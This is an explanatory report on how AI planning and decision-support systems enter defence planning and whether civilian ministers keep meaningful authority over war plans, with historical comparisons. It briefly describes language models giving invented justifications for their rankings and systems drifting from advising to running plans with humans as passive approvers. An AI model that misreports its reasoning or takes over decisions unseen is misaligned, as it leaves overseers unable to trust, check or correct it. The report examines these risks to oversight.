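# AI Decision Support in Defence Planning and the Authority of Civilian Ministers

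## What is AI decision support in defence planning, and what would meaningful ministerial authority be?

AI decision support in defence planning is the use of machine learning or language models to help armed forces and defence ministries prepare military plans. The software sorts intelligence reports, forecasts what an adversary may do, and drafts and compares ways of reaching an objective. A person then decides. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision support systems back to the 1970s, when they ran on hand-written decision trees.

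An AI planning system is software that uses machine learning or language models to propose, compare, revise or carry out military plans. Decision support is a narrower term for AI output that informs a human decision but does not formally make it. The word "formally" matters because a minister, the civilian political head of a defence ministry, can keep every legal power over a plan while officials and software together determine what it contains.

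Countries give that legal power to different offices. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Our governance*, Britain's Secretary of State for Defence commands the armed forces through the Defence Council, under the royal prerogative (powers that ministers exercise in the Crown's name without a statute). The French constitution makes the president head of the armed forces. Germany's Basic Law gives command to the defence minister in peacetime and to the chancellor in a declared state of defence. The US Secretary of Defense, also called Secretary of War, answers to a president who is commander-in-chief. Some decisions therefore belong to an office above the minister's, though the minister usually still passes on the advice.

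### One plan, from guidance to execution

Suppose that a government wants to reinforce an ally under threat, and that the tanks and ammunition have to travel by sea.

The minister, with the head of government and the cabinet, decides what the deployment is for, what it must avoid and how it should end. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026), which Britain's Chiefs of Staff also issue, defines that last element, the end state, as a "political-strategic statement of conditions" for an acceptable conclusion. In Britain the Permanent Secretary, the ministry's senior civil servant, heads the department that gives policy direction. The Chief of the Defence Staff, the most senior officer, commands the heads of the navy, army and air force and leads a new Military Strategic Headquarters, according to a ministerial statement that UK Parliament published in April 2025.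 Army Technology, a trade outlet, listed war planning among that officer's duties in its report on the Defence Secretary's speech of February 2025. These roles are recent. The Ministry of Defence notes that its older handbook, *How defence works*, stopped being accurate when the reform took effect on 31 March 2025. In a NATO operation the North Atlantic Council, where the member governments sit, gives the political direction, and the alliance's strategic headquarters turns it into orders for lower commands.

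Intelligence analysts then assess the threat, and a joint command, the headquarters that plans and runs an operation across all the services, works out what the task involves. Its planners describe the adversary's most likely and most dangerous actions, and make assumptions where facts are missing. Under NATO doctrine, planners may make an assumption only if it is logical, realistic and necessary for planning to continue, and they may not assume a serious problem away. In one example from the doctrine, heavy forces cannot land quickly at a seaport with limited capacity, so planners must send troops ahead to expand it, agree on its use with the host country and keep alternatives ready. In the reinforcement plan, suppose the planners assume that the host government will open its one deep-water port within two days.

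The planners next write several courses of action and check that each is feasible, worth the likely losses and use of resources, complete, suited to the mission and different enough from the others to make a comparison useful. They fix or drop any course that fails a test before it reaches the commander. They then wargame the remaining courses against the adversary's probable moves and recommend one. The commander may accept it, change it, merge it with another or ask the staff for a new one. NATO treats wargame results as indications of risk and opportunity, never as proof that a course works.

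The joint commander then approves a concept of operations and sends it to the strategic level, and nobody can finalise the detailed plan until that concept has higher approval. The minister, or in NATO the Council, therefore receives the finished plan after commanders have discarded most of the possibilities. When the political authority authorises a main plan, it also automatically authorises the support plans for deployment, communications and supply. American doctrine puts more emphasis on the minister's options. A revision of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Planning* that replaced a 2011 edition required the major US commands to produce several feasible options for the Secretary of Defense's decisions, and to identify the operational and strategic risks.

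Commanders and their staffs keep revising the plan during execution as circumstances change. A change in the political aim calls for a revised plan or a new one.

### Where AI can enter

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) sort the outputs of decision support into description, prediction and recommendation. All three have a place in the sequence, as do simulation and the revision of tasks.

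| Step | What an AI planning system can do | What the minister then relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence assessment | Sort and summarise reports; pick out ships or vehicles in images | Nothing important fell out of the summary |
| Assumptions | Forecast sailing times, shortages or enemy moves | The forecast concerns something that data can predict |
| Courses of action | Draft options and rank them | The options differ in more than detail |
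| Comparison | Simulate each option against enemy responses | The inputs and the scoring reflect the minister's aims |
| Execution | Propose revised tasks, or issue them | Changes stay inside what the minister approved |

The second row includes predictions that differ greatly in reliability. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University separates predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about people. A ship's sailing time depends mostly on distance, speed and weather. It is harder to predict whether the neighbour will respond by mining the approaches to the port, because that depends on people's decisions and wars supply few cases from which software could learn. A briefing paper may still print both forecasts in the same table, to the same number of decimal places.

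AI output can reach the minister even from headquarters far from the ministry. The strategic level deals with national and allied objectives and the resources for them. The operational level plans campaigns and major operations within a region, and the tactical level plans what particular land, sea or air forces will do. In NATO, joint commands combine approved tactical plans into an operational plan, and the strategic headquarters incorporates that plan, once approved, into its own. An estimate that a language model wrote in a naval headquarters can therefore reach the minister in a document that nobody in the ministry used AI to write.

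### Rules, classifiers and language models

How much trust an output deserves depends on what kind of software produced it. Wood and colleagues ask writers to avoid the word "AI" wherever they can, because a criticism of one kind of system often does not apply to another.

A rule-based system applies rules that people wrote, such as one excluding any port too shallow for the ships. When it goes wrong, the likely cause is a missing rule, an outdated rule or a wrong figure, which a patient official can in principle find.

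Developers train a machine-learning classifier on many labelled images, and it then sorts new ones into categories, such as warship and merchant ship. CSET warns that these systems tend to fail in settings that differ from their training data, and that patchy sensors or enemy deception can skew the data. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) adds that a high accuracy score does not show whether the next answer is right. A classifier that is 99 per cent accurate would mislabel about 100 ships in 10,000, and the score does not show which ones. Some of those errors may be ones that no human observer would make, and the classifier's inner workings are often too opaque to show the reason.

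A language model generates text from patterns it learned in very large collections of writing. It can draft a course of action in minutes, but its mistakes read like competent staff writing. The risks CSET lists include confident false statements, invented justifications and users becoming more willing to accept a wrong recommendation. Invented justifications matter most to a minister. If asked why it ranked the deep-water port first, the model will give reasons, but they may have nothing to do with how it produced the ranking.

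Products mix these types. Wood and colleagues describe Palantir's MetaConstellation, which combines image recognition, text analysis, alert rules that users write, and a box for questions in plain English. It is therefore more useful to ask officials which component produced the figure behind a recommendation than to ask whether the AI is reliable.

### Proposing a plan and running one

Some AI planning systems only recommend actions, while others run the plan, issuing tasks or changing it without a new human approval each time. Suppose the port clogs on the third day of the deployment. A system that only recommends would show the staff that half the convoy could unload faster at a smaller harbour up the coast, and an officer would decide. A system that runs the plan would redirect the ships, rebook the trains and reassign the escorts by itself. The change might be sensible, but it might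 also bring warships nearer to the neighbour's waters, and the minister may have wanted to keep that decision.

This kind of delegation is not improper in itself. Armed forces already practise what NATO calls mission command, in which the senior commander sets the intent and subordinates choose how to carry it out. The main question is whether the minister knew that software would have such latitude, and knew the limits of that latitude.

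A system can drift from supporting decisions towards making them without anyone redesigning the software. If changes arrive every minute and an officer clicks to approve each one, the system still counts as decision support, though it is close to running the plan. Blanchard and Bruun describe a similar drift in targeting, where over-reliance can make a person a "passive approver" of the system's recommendations. Pressure to plan quickly encourages this drift. For operations that combine land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, NATO wants commanders to resolve as quickly as possible any step or feedback loop that slows planning, and a hurried staff could easily see a ministerial review as such a step.

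Autonomous weapons are a separate category. Once activated, they can identify and select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. They need not contain any AI, and some classifications include landmines. Their errors do harm directly, whereas bad advice does harm only when somebody acts on it. Software can carry out a plan without being a weapon, for example by rerouting cargo ships. An autonomous weapon may carry out just one task in a plan that people wrote unaided.

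### Five tests of meaningful authority

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons and refers to control that amounts to more than a person's nominal presence. Amoroso and colleagues extend it to decision support, where humans keep authority by design but time pressure, opacity and habit can erode it. They cite press reports on Israeli targeting in Gaza, in which an anonymous source described spending about 20 seconds on each name on a machine-generated list. This testimony is unverified and concerns reviewers far below any minister. Ministers normally have more time to approve a plan, but they too can hold a power without being able to use it.

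Meaningful authority, for a minister, is the working power to set aims and limits, see real alternatives, refuse, change or stop a plan, and answer for it. It comes down to five tests:

1. **The minister sets the aims and limits.** This covers the measure by which software ranks the options. If the ranking rewards speed and ignores the risk of escalation, whoever chose that measure has set part of the aim.
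2. **The minister sees real alternatives.** They should differ in risk, means or purpose, and include a non-military course where one exists.
3. **The minister knows the main assumptions.** These are the ones that would change the choice if they proved false.
4. **The minister can refuse or stop the plan in time.** A refusal has to be possible before events make it pointless or ruinous.
5. **The minister can explain the decision afterwards.** The explanation has to give reasons, and a score is not a reason.

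None of this requires a minister to understand neural networks or approve every change of route. A minister can also fail these tests without AI, if a rushed staff working with paper and maps has one favourite plan. The tests conflict, because developing more alternatives and checking assumptions more carefully take time needed to meet the fourth test. When headquarters plan one after another, NATO advises each to use no more than a third of the time remaining. With 72 hours until the ships sail, the strategic headquarters could take 24 and the joint command 16, leaving 32 for the units that load and move. A minister who first sees the plan on the third day can still refuse it, but only after most of that work is done. Faster drafting could get the plan to the minister sooner. It could also save no time overall, as Amoroso and colleagues argue for nuclear early warning, where checking the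 machine's output may take as long as the machine saved.

A minister's approval can be legally valid yet fail all five tests. In a hypothetical version of the sea deployment, the minister asks for a force that will reassure the ally without alarming its neighbour. Staff enter this into a planning system as a request for the largest force to arrive as quickly as possible. The system generates forty options, and officials put the top three into a paper. All three use the same port and differ only in the order of sailing. Officials put the assumption that the port will open within two days in an annex. The minister receives the paper at six in the evening, when the tanks are already aboard and the ships are due to sail on the eight o'clock tide, and signs it.

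The legal test is met, because the right office-holder approved a deployment that government lawyers had cleared. But a scoring rule had replaced the minister's aim, the three options were versions of one plan, and the minister did not see the assumption that mattered. Refusal would have left a loaded convoy at the quay. When the host government keeps the port shut for a week, members of parliament ask why nobody prepared a second harbour. A British minister could not leave the answer to the software or the staff, because under the Ministry of Defence's *How Defence works* (2010) the Secretary of State is accountable to Parliament for all the ministry's activities. Yet the minister can say only that the option scored highest. Even officials may struggle to reconstruct more than that. Anna Nadibaidze, a researcher at the University of Southern Denmark, told Marijan in *Q&A* in summer 2025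 that AI's exact role is hard to track because it can inform a decision indirectly as well as directly. A paper on the first day, with one option through another harbour and the two-day assumption on its front page, would have given the minister a real choice.

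## Which AI planning systems do defence ministries use, and how close are they to ministers?

U.S. Transportation Command (Transcom), which moves troops and cargo for every other US command, used AI during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. Each morning its commander, General Randall Reed, could ask a software agent what had happened in the past 24 hours and within about 15 seconds get a summary of what had moved and what was late. *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) attributes this account to Ryan Samuelson, Transcom's chief data and AI officer.

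Reed answers directly to the Secretary of Defense. The public accounts of Thunderforge, Maven and Britain's Asgard also describe AI output going to commanders and their staffs, and none describes it reaching a minister. It could still reach one through a staff paper, an intelligence assessment, or a display that commanders share with the ministry.

The evidence for these systems is uneven. A contract shows what a ministry paid for, which may differ from what it received. Official statements are more useful for learning a system's purpose than its results, and companies' claims are partly advertising. Reports of actual use are the most direct evidence of how close the systems are to ministers, but many rely on one official's word.

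### Drafting a war plan with Thunderforge

Thunderforge is the American project most closely related to the plans that ministers approve. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys from commercial technology firms, asked companies for the system in 2024 and announced a prototype contract with Scale AI in March 2025. According to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025), the first users are Indo-Pacific Command and European Command, which plan and run American operations in their regions. Scale supplies AI agents (software that carries out a chain of steps towards a goal), Microsoft supplies language models, and Anduril supplies Lattice, a platform that combines data from drones and other sensors. DIU expected the two commands to use the system to develop campaigns, divide resources across a theatre and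 make strategic assessments. Defense One (2025) reported that DIU did not disclose the contract's value.

The capabilities that the US military asked for make it possible to follow a plan through the system. For the reinforcement of the threatened ally, the steps would run roughly like this:

1. Planners feed in large volumes of material: intelligence reports, port surveys, shipping schedules, doctrine and the minister's guidance.
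2. Language models summarise it and look for patterns, such as a class of ship that no berth at the second harbour can take.
3. The system drafts an operations plan, a shorter concept plan or an order, and runs automated wargames of the courses of action.
4. It produces a comparison of each course's advantages, disadvantages and risks.
5. A planner on the commander's staff corrects the draft and passes it up. The commander chooses a course and recommends it to the Pentagon.

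The Secretary of Defense receives a comparison of risks that the software drafted and a staff officer edited, but does not use the software at any point in this sequence. The Secretary may have no way to tell which lines came from the software and which from the officer.

It is unclear how much of this worked in late 2026. In *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, a post on Scale's own site, Tadross and Jonker (2026) called the existing systems prototypes and wrote about the most ambitious features in the future tense. Agents would run thousands of simulations overnight and produce "living plans" that repair themselves as the battle changes. They also looked forward to moving the commander from "in the loop", where a person approves each step, to "on the loop", where a person supervises and can step in. A system that repaired plans under that kind of supervision would be running them, whereas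 DIU's 2025 announcement covered only help for planners.

In October 2026 the news digest *Media Monitor* (2026) credited the outlet Breaking Defense with a report that both commands were using the technology. It added that independent testers had found planning teams 36 per cent faster at mission analysis, with work at least as good as that of control groups. *Media Monitor* identifies the testers only as "a leading defense research organization". The item also promotes an eBook from Scale AI, and the same figure appears in the title of the company's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored download on Defense One's website. The claim that Thunderforge is in use, rather than only under contract, is therefore best treated as the company's.

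Space Command has tried something similar with other tools. *US Space Command APEX summit explores AI for campaign planning* (Oxford, 2026) describes a four-day meeting in November 2025 at which more than 70 leaders and staff used three AI tools to help develop the command's 2026 campaign order. Staff first gathered the doctrine and manuals that the tools would draw on, and afterwards checked the results. One of the organisers called the process "AI generated, human curated". To get many options, the planners gave each of four teams a different viewpoint, such as Space Command supporting another command or receiving support from one, so some of the variety came from people.

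The US Army is working on the same problem at a lower level. In July 2026 its research laboratory took COA-GPT, an experimental tool that generates courses of action, to a large exercise in California, aiming to cut planning from hours or days to seconds. Amar Marathe, who manages the programme, says in DVIDS's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* that communicating intent clearly to machines is a major scientific hurdle. His team lets officers convey their intent by drawing on a shared map. A minister's intent, such as reassuring one country without alarming its neighbour, is harder to show on a map.

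### Maven, GenAI.mil and the war with Iran

Reed's morning summary drew on the Maven Smart System, a Palantir product that grew out of a Pentagon programme nearly ten years old. Maven brings satellite images, radar, ship and aircraft tracks and classified intelligence into one interface, where image-recognition models pick out possible targets. Transcom used Maven for transport. Transcom's leaders put data scientists on the operations floor with military staff and gave them 24 hours to produce a first working version of each tool. They built about 33 tools in two weeks. About half were still in use that autumn, according to The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*. The publication found no second independent source for the figure of 33.

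Maven can list targets for a strike cell and late aircraft for a four-star general, so the product's name is a poor guide to how close it comes to a minister's decisions. NATO bought its own version from Palantir in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, the alliance's strategic-level command.

GenAI.mil, by contrast, is a set of general-purpose language models for the whole US defence department. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, announced it in December 2025 for a workforce of more than 3 million. Savage Minds' *Perilous Surrender*, a hostile opinion piece, lists Google's Gemini as its first model, with Grok and a military version of ChatGPT added later. The department made its use mandatory, and a task force now places technical experts in operational units (Collins, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*, July 2026). In November,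 the Pentagon renamed the office that set up the task force the "Super Intelligence Office". It said that existing programmes would continue, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

Siegel's *Army Pioneers Use of Generative AI “Data Minutes” for Multi-Domain Missions* reports that, according to Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, the department added about 1,420,000 AI users in a year. That is a rise of 1,775 per cent, which implies a starting point of about 80,000. Michael divides the department's AI into enterprise, intelligence and warfighting levels, but the total covers all users, so we cannot tell from it how many were working on plans. GenAI.mil may matter more to a minister than its resemblance to office software suggests, because anyone who drafts a briefing paper can use it, and the paper need never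 pass through anything the department calls a planning system.

The drive to adopt AI came from the minister himself. Savage Minds quotes a January 2026 memorandum in which Hegseth called for an "AI-first" force "across all components, from front to back". He was using his authority over what the department buys and uses, but this does not let him identify which sentences in a particular war plan came from a model.

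The boldest public claim about AI in campaign planning comes from Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton, Britain's Chief of the Defence Staff. In *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week* (2026), he said that Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic, had been central to US campaign planning in Iran. Knighton is presumably well informed, but the benefit he described was faster identification and striking of targets, which is only part of campaign planning. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* likewise reported that US forces had used Claude with Maven to help select targets, and that they struck 1,000 in the first 24 hours. Brad Cooper, the American commander for the region, confirmed only that his forces were using advanced AI tools to process large amounts of data. These accounts are decent evidence that AI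 was used in targeting, but they don't establish whether a model helped to write the options from which Hegseth or the president chose. Claude's status is also uncertain, because the Pentagon has designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over permitted uses.

### Britain and Ukraine

The British Army uses Asgard mainly for targeting. Computer Weekly reported that in January 2026 the Ministry of Defence gave 26 firms four-year contracts under the programme, through a framework covering the "Decide" part of the cycle from detecting a target to striking it. Knighton said in June that soldiers in Estonia were developing and proving the system. Luke Pollard, a junior defence minister, said in a written answer that one part, ASGARD DECIDE, combines intelligence, operational planning and target data. UA.News' *UK Royal Air Force uses AI for electronic warfare* reported his answer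 via the UK Defence Journal.

General Sir Roly Walker, the head of the Army, has claimed that Asgard cut a corps headquarters' planning cycle from 72 hours to 60 minutes. The claim appears in *Quân đội Anh lên kế hoạch tác chiến*, a Vietnamese news report, which is a weak source for it. Walker also said that a corps could strike ten times as many targets in 24 hours, so the 60 minutes probably refers to planning strikes, and ministers should not take it as the time needed to plan a campaign.

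The Royal Air Force's Project BOYD shows how easily the two kinds of planning blur. It is a series of demonstrators meant to speed up what Pollard, in another written answer, called "command and control planning cycles". West, in *RAF led Project BOYD to explore AI driven planning*, took this to mean that BOYD focused on commanders' decisions rather than automated targeting. But in February 2026 Pollard told Parliament that BOYD and Asgard both belong to the digital targeting web, the ministry's plan to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons (Pollard 2026, *Military Intelligence*). BOYD may well improve planning in general, but the ministry places it within its targeting work.

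The British project closest to a minister's decisions had barely begun in mid-2026. In June the government announced the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, which has £100m according to its official page, *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)*. It reports to the Chief of the Defence Staff, Sir Richard Knighton. One of its four tasks is to automate operational planning, starting with tools in which several AI agents work together in the Permanent Joint Headquarters, which plans and runs British operations overseas. Knighton complained that such headquarters had "ballooned in size" and said he wanted "technology enabled by people" instead of today's people enabled by technology. He let the taskforce sign contracts and spend money without several layers of approval. He also called the forces' existing uses of AI small-scale and to some extent experimental.

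Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has announced the launch of A1, an AI centre within his ministry that has British government support. Its tasks include analysing combat data, forecasting enemy actions and developing new command tools, according to the Ukrainian outlet glavnoe.in.ua. Because the centre is part of the ministry, its forecasts could pass through fewer military staffs before reaching the minister. Ukraine's older system, Delta, serves combat forces by giving them a shared digital picture of the battlefield.

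| System | Main users | What it serves | Status in late 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thunderforge | Planners at two US regional commands | Campaign plans | Prototype; company reports use | Contract, official statement, company's claim |
| Maven Smart System | US commands, including Transcom | Targeting and transport | In use | Named official, press reports |
| GenAI.mil | Whole US department | Any staff work | In use, mandatory | Official statements in the press |
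| COA-GPT | US Army researchers and soldiers | Battlefield plans | Experiment | Official statement |
| Asgard, with ASGARD DECIDE | British Army | Mainly targeting | In development with troops | Contract notice, official speech, relayed written answer |
| Project BOYD | Royal Air Force | Planning within the targeting web | Demonstrators | Written answers |
| TF RAID planning tools | Permanent Joint Headquarters | Plans for overseas operations | Announced in June | Official speech |
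| A1 centre | Ukrainian defence ministry | Analysis and forecasts | Launch announced | Minister's statement in the press |

### How AI output could reach a minister

An AI-drafted plan would most likely reach a minister through a staff paper. Thunderforge's first users write the campaign plans for the Pacific and Europe, and the Permanent Joint Headquarters writes plans that British ministers have to approve. The contract and the speech show that both governments want AI to draft plans at this level. The last step, from AI draft to minister's paper, is an inference from how planning works.

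AI output can also reach ministers less visibly, through intelligence assessments. *UK military AI programmes*, a list last updated in May 2026 by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, includes two Defence Intelligence projects, SPOTTER and SQUINTER, whose software detects and identifies objects in satellite images. The group believes both are running at Corsham, a military site in western England. If the software counts the vessels in a neighbouring country's harbour, an analyst might write the count into a report, and the report might support a judgement about that country's readiness, which the minister then reads. Nobody has hidden anything, but the count is no longer labelled as software output by the time it supports the judgement.

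Transcom's documented use of AI involves politics as well as logistics. When the war began, the command's political adviser faced hundreds of pages of State Department cables. Its data scientists built a tool that processed them all and summarised those likely to affect Transcom, including ones on access to bases and restrictions on overflight. Governments negotiate these matters with each other, and the outcome can decide whether a plan works. Spain blocked access early in the operation, and Samuelson has said that Transcom then used AI agents to assess airfields. If a cable had reported that a host government was wavering and the tool had classed it as irrelevant, the adviser might have unknowingly passed on a false assumption. Vincent's report does not suggest that this happened.

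Shared displays are the newest route. The commander of US Central Command, who ran the war, sees Transcom's data feeds on a dashboard through shared links instead of slides and emails. Extending such a link to a minister's office would be technically simple, though the published accounts of Transcom's tools don't describe any link beyond the commander. The minister would get fresher information but could lose the record that a slide deck provides, with a date and an author, for an inquiry a year later. Because a live screen keeps changing, nobody can reconstruct what the minister saw before deciding unless somebody stores what it showed at the time.

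### What secrecy leaves unknown

In May 2025, a British member of parliament asked whether the defence ministry had used AI to support routine operations and "policy work for operational matters". Pollard (2025), in *Ministry of Defence*, replied that AI support to routine operations was "ambitious, safe and responsible" and in line with the ministry's rules, and that commanders remain responsible for their decisions. He neither confirmed nor denied its use in policy work. The next month, answering a question about exercises and simulations, Pollard (2025), in *Armed Forces*, said the ministry's AI "may include" large language models. These answers leave open whether AI has shaped advice to ministers.

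Such facts emerge slowly, as with Project DEEP THOUGHT. The ministry first refused a freedom-of-information request that covered the project, then released its name, and in May 2026 Drone Wars UK still had almost no further detail. Pollard later disclosed, in the written answer relayed by UA.News, that the Royal Air Force project applies AI to data on enemy radio and radar signals to support operational decisions. How well it works and who reads the results remain undisclosed. Little beyond the names is known about two other programmes on the group's list, OMNIA and Organon, and the group expects that others are entirely classified. Samuelson, who was unusually open about Transcom, also said that many details of its other tools are classified.

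This skews the public picture towards the cargo, exercises and pilot projects that officials can talk about, and towards whatever companies want to sell. The plans that a minister personally approves are among the most secret documents a government holds, so outsiders would expect to hear nothing about AI in them whether or not it was used. Outsiders also do not know whether officials mark the machine-written parts of a ministerial paper, or keep the drafts that a model produced and a commander rejected.

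## How did civilian leaders review complex war plans before AI?

For more than a century, civilian leaders have had to judge war plans they could see only in part. Enough documents and testimony survive to compare four cases: Germany's mobilisation in 1914, the American nuclear war plan, Robert McNamara's Office of Systems Analysis, and the intelligence on Iraq's supposed weapons in 2002 and 2003. The Iraq case is more about the evidence for going to war than a plan for fighting one, but ministers depended on their advisers in much the same way.

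### Germany's railway timetable in 1914

On 1 August 1914, the day Germany mobilised, its ambassador in London reported that Britain might keep France neutral if Germany did not attack it. Kaiser Wilhelm II told Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, to send the whole army east against Russia instead. Moltke said this was impossible because his staff had spent a year planning the deployment of a million men, and a sudden change would produce a disorganised crowd without supplies. The Kaiser did hold back a division that was about to enter Luxembourg. Late that night, a message from King George V showed that the ambassador had misunderstood, and the Kaiser let the advance west go ahead.

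Germany's civilian head of government in 1914, Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had no authority over the war plan, because the army answered directly to the Kaiser. Bethmann Hollweg had known for years that German troops would cross Belgium, but according to the historian Annika Mombauer, he learned only on 31 July that the plan opened with a surprise attack on the Belgian fortress city of Liège within days of mobilisation. Such an early attack left him very little time for diplomacy.

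Historians doubt that the plan was as rigid as Moltke claimed. The best-known record of the conversation is his own, which he wrote that November after losing his command. In *The Guns of August* (1962), Barbara Tuchman describes a post-war book by General Hermann von Staab, who had run the General Staff's railway division. Staab argued, with charts, that he could have moved four of the seven armies to the eastern front by 15 August. But he was defending his department's reputation, and the armies would still have needed supplies and orders when they arrived.

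The German General Staff updated a separate plan for a main deployment against Russia until 1913. If Moltke was right on 1 August 1914 that the army could not be redirected east, it was largely because his own staff had dropped that plan the year before. A chancellor with the right to review war plans each year could have objected in 1913. By the evening of 1 August, the Kaiser had nobody outside the General Staff who could check what Moltke told him about the trains.

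### The American nuclear war plan

*The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004) quotes the historian David Rosenberg, who called the first comprehensive American plan for nuclear war "an American Schlieffen Plan", after the general whose ideas shaped Germany's 1914 war plan. The Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP) combined the nuclear forces of the army, navy and air force in a single attack on the Soviet Union, China and their allies. It was due to take effect in April 1961. A first strike using all American nuclear forces would send more than 3,200 weapons to 1,060 targets, and retaliation using only the forces on high alert would send 1,706 weapons to 725. President Eisenhower said that the first report he received on the plan "frighten[ed] the devil out of me".

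Estimates of the dead varied widely. The journalist Fred Kaplan, who read navy files on the plan while they were briefly open, gave 285 million for the full attack. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) adds 104 million Chinese and 2.3 million Poles to the number in its title, for a total of about 214 million. Burr warns that the planners counted mainly blast effects and therefore badly underestimated the destruction from mass fires.

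The number of weapons came from technical rules that a short briefing could easily leave out. One was damage expectancy, the required probability of severe damage to a target. Under the plan's criteria, a city like Nagasaki needed three 80-kiloton weapons, with a combined explosive power about eleven times that of the bomb the United States had dropped there. A president who heard only the total could object that it was too high, but he needed to know the rule to understand why it was so high.

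McNamara, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, was briefed on the plan in February 1961 at the Nebraska headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. According to Kaplan's *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), its commander, General Thomas Power, told McNamara he hoped the secretary had no friends or relations in Albania, because the command would have to wipe it out. The head of the Marine Corps was worried because the plan treated communist countries as one list, whether or not they were at war with the United States.

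General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, briefed Kennedy on the American nuclear war plan on 13 September 1961. In the text of the briefing, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan* (1961), Lemnitzer introduced the plan as the "optimum employment" of American nuclear forces. Army, navy and Marine leaders had already criticised the plan as too inflexible, and Lemnitzer defended it in the briefing.

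During that summer's Berlin crisis, the White House aide Carl Kaysen produced a rival analysis of the plan. He examined its targets, planning factors and limitations, and proposed replacing its opening strike with a small surprise attack on Soviet long-range nuclear forces. General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, received a summary of his analysis, *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), six days before Lemnitzer's briefing. On 19 September Taylor sent Lemnitzer his own memorandum on strategic air planning, since released in full.

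Kaysen's alternative was itself a risky plan for nuclear war, but it gave the president something to compare with the official plan. Its practical effect was modest. The Joint Chiefs agreed to options that spared some targets or struck only military ones, but the attacks in the next version of the official plan were still so large that one insider called them "five choices for massive retaliation".

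Kennedy also lacked some of the information he would have needed to use the plan. The State Department's *Editorial Note* cites an August 1962 memorandum from his naval aide, which said that the president's emergency briefcase left out some information because Lemnitzer had told Kennedy that he could not carry out the SIOP without consulting the Defense Department. Censors later deleted the subject of that information from the published memorandum.

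Over the next two decades, planners kept writing large attack options even though presidents and secretaries of defense repeatedly asked for smaller ones, as *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020) shows. In 1974 President Nixon approved new guidance, and his Secretary of Defense, James Schlesinger, ordered a range of attack options, including limited ones, but the plan that took effect in early 1976 had no limited strikes. In 1980 President Carter signed a directive that called for ways to withhold attacks on certain targets. Civilian leaders took years to discover that commanders followed the detailed guidance loosely and that some options meant to spare cities would have destroyed them.

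*Strategic Weapons* (1991), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, describes the formal process for writing the SIOP, the US nuclear war plan. The president issued broad guidance, the Secretary of Defense added assumptions, objectives and constraints, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs set the damage criteria, and the planners then wrote the plan. But Burr writes that nobody had the job of checking the finished plan against the president's guidance. The planning staff worked in Nebraska, far from the civilians in Washington, and some planners thought civilians did not need to know how the military would preserve the ability to launch missiles under attack. The result was an information asymmetry, because the people giving the orders could not see what the planners did with them.

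In the mid-1980s Frank Miller, a civilian official in the Secretary of Defense's office, assembled a group of analysts who obtained the targeting data, compared it with the guidance, and found no limited options and no real way to spare cities. With the support of Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, they wrote guidance for a real option to withhold attacks on cities and for a new set of limited strikes. They also removed conflicts that would have sent American pilots in Europe to attack targets that other commands already covered. Burr's account of these discoveries relies mainly on Miller's recollections in the memoirs of General George Lee Butler, and the government had not released the documents when Burr wrote.

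A fuller review followed as the Cold War ended. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Scratches Nuclear Targets in Soviet Bloc* reports that a small team of senior Pentagon civilians spent two years on it, with little input from the White House or other agencies. The team removed more than 1,000 of the plan's roughly 8,500 targets, and perhaps more than 2,000, including reserve airstrips and unmanned command posts. It also changed the rules that assigned four or more weapons to a single target, so fewer weapons were needed even for targets that stayed in the plan.

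Some of this would probably have happened anyway, because about 1,000 of the deleted targets were in eastern Europe, which Soviet forces were leaving. The newspaper's sources also said that military leaders, not civilians, had asked for the review, and they credited Secretary of Defense Dick Cheney with spending enough time to understand the issues. Butler, by then head of Strategic Air Command, promised to examine every proposed target himself. The civilians therefore had the data, the minister's attention and military support, and we cannot tell from this case how they would have fared without that support. The group's small size was also a drawback. In January 1992 the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that other senior officials and outside specialists thought such questions went beyond the Pentagon's expertise.

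### McNamara's own analysts

Before 1961, the Secretary of Defense had few people of his own to test the requests he received from each armed service. McNamara began building a larger analytical staff that year. He hired economists from RAND, a research corporation with close ties to the air force, and by 1965 one of them, Alain Enthoven, ran the Office of Systems Analysis as an assistant secretary. Its analysts examined what different forces would achieve, what they would cost, and which assumptions most affected the results.

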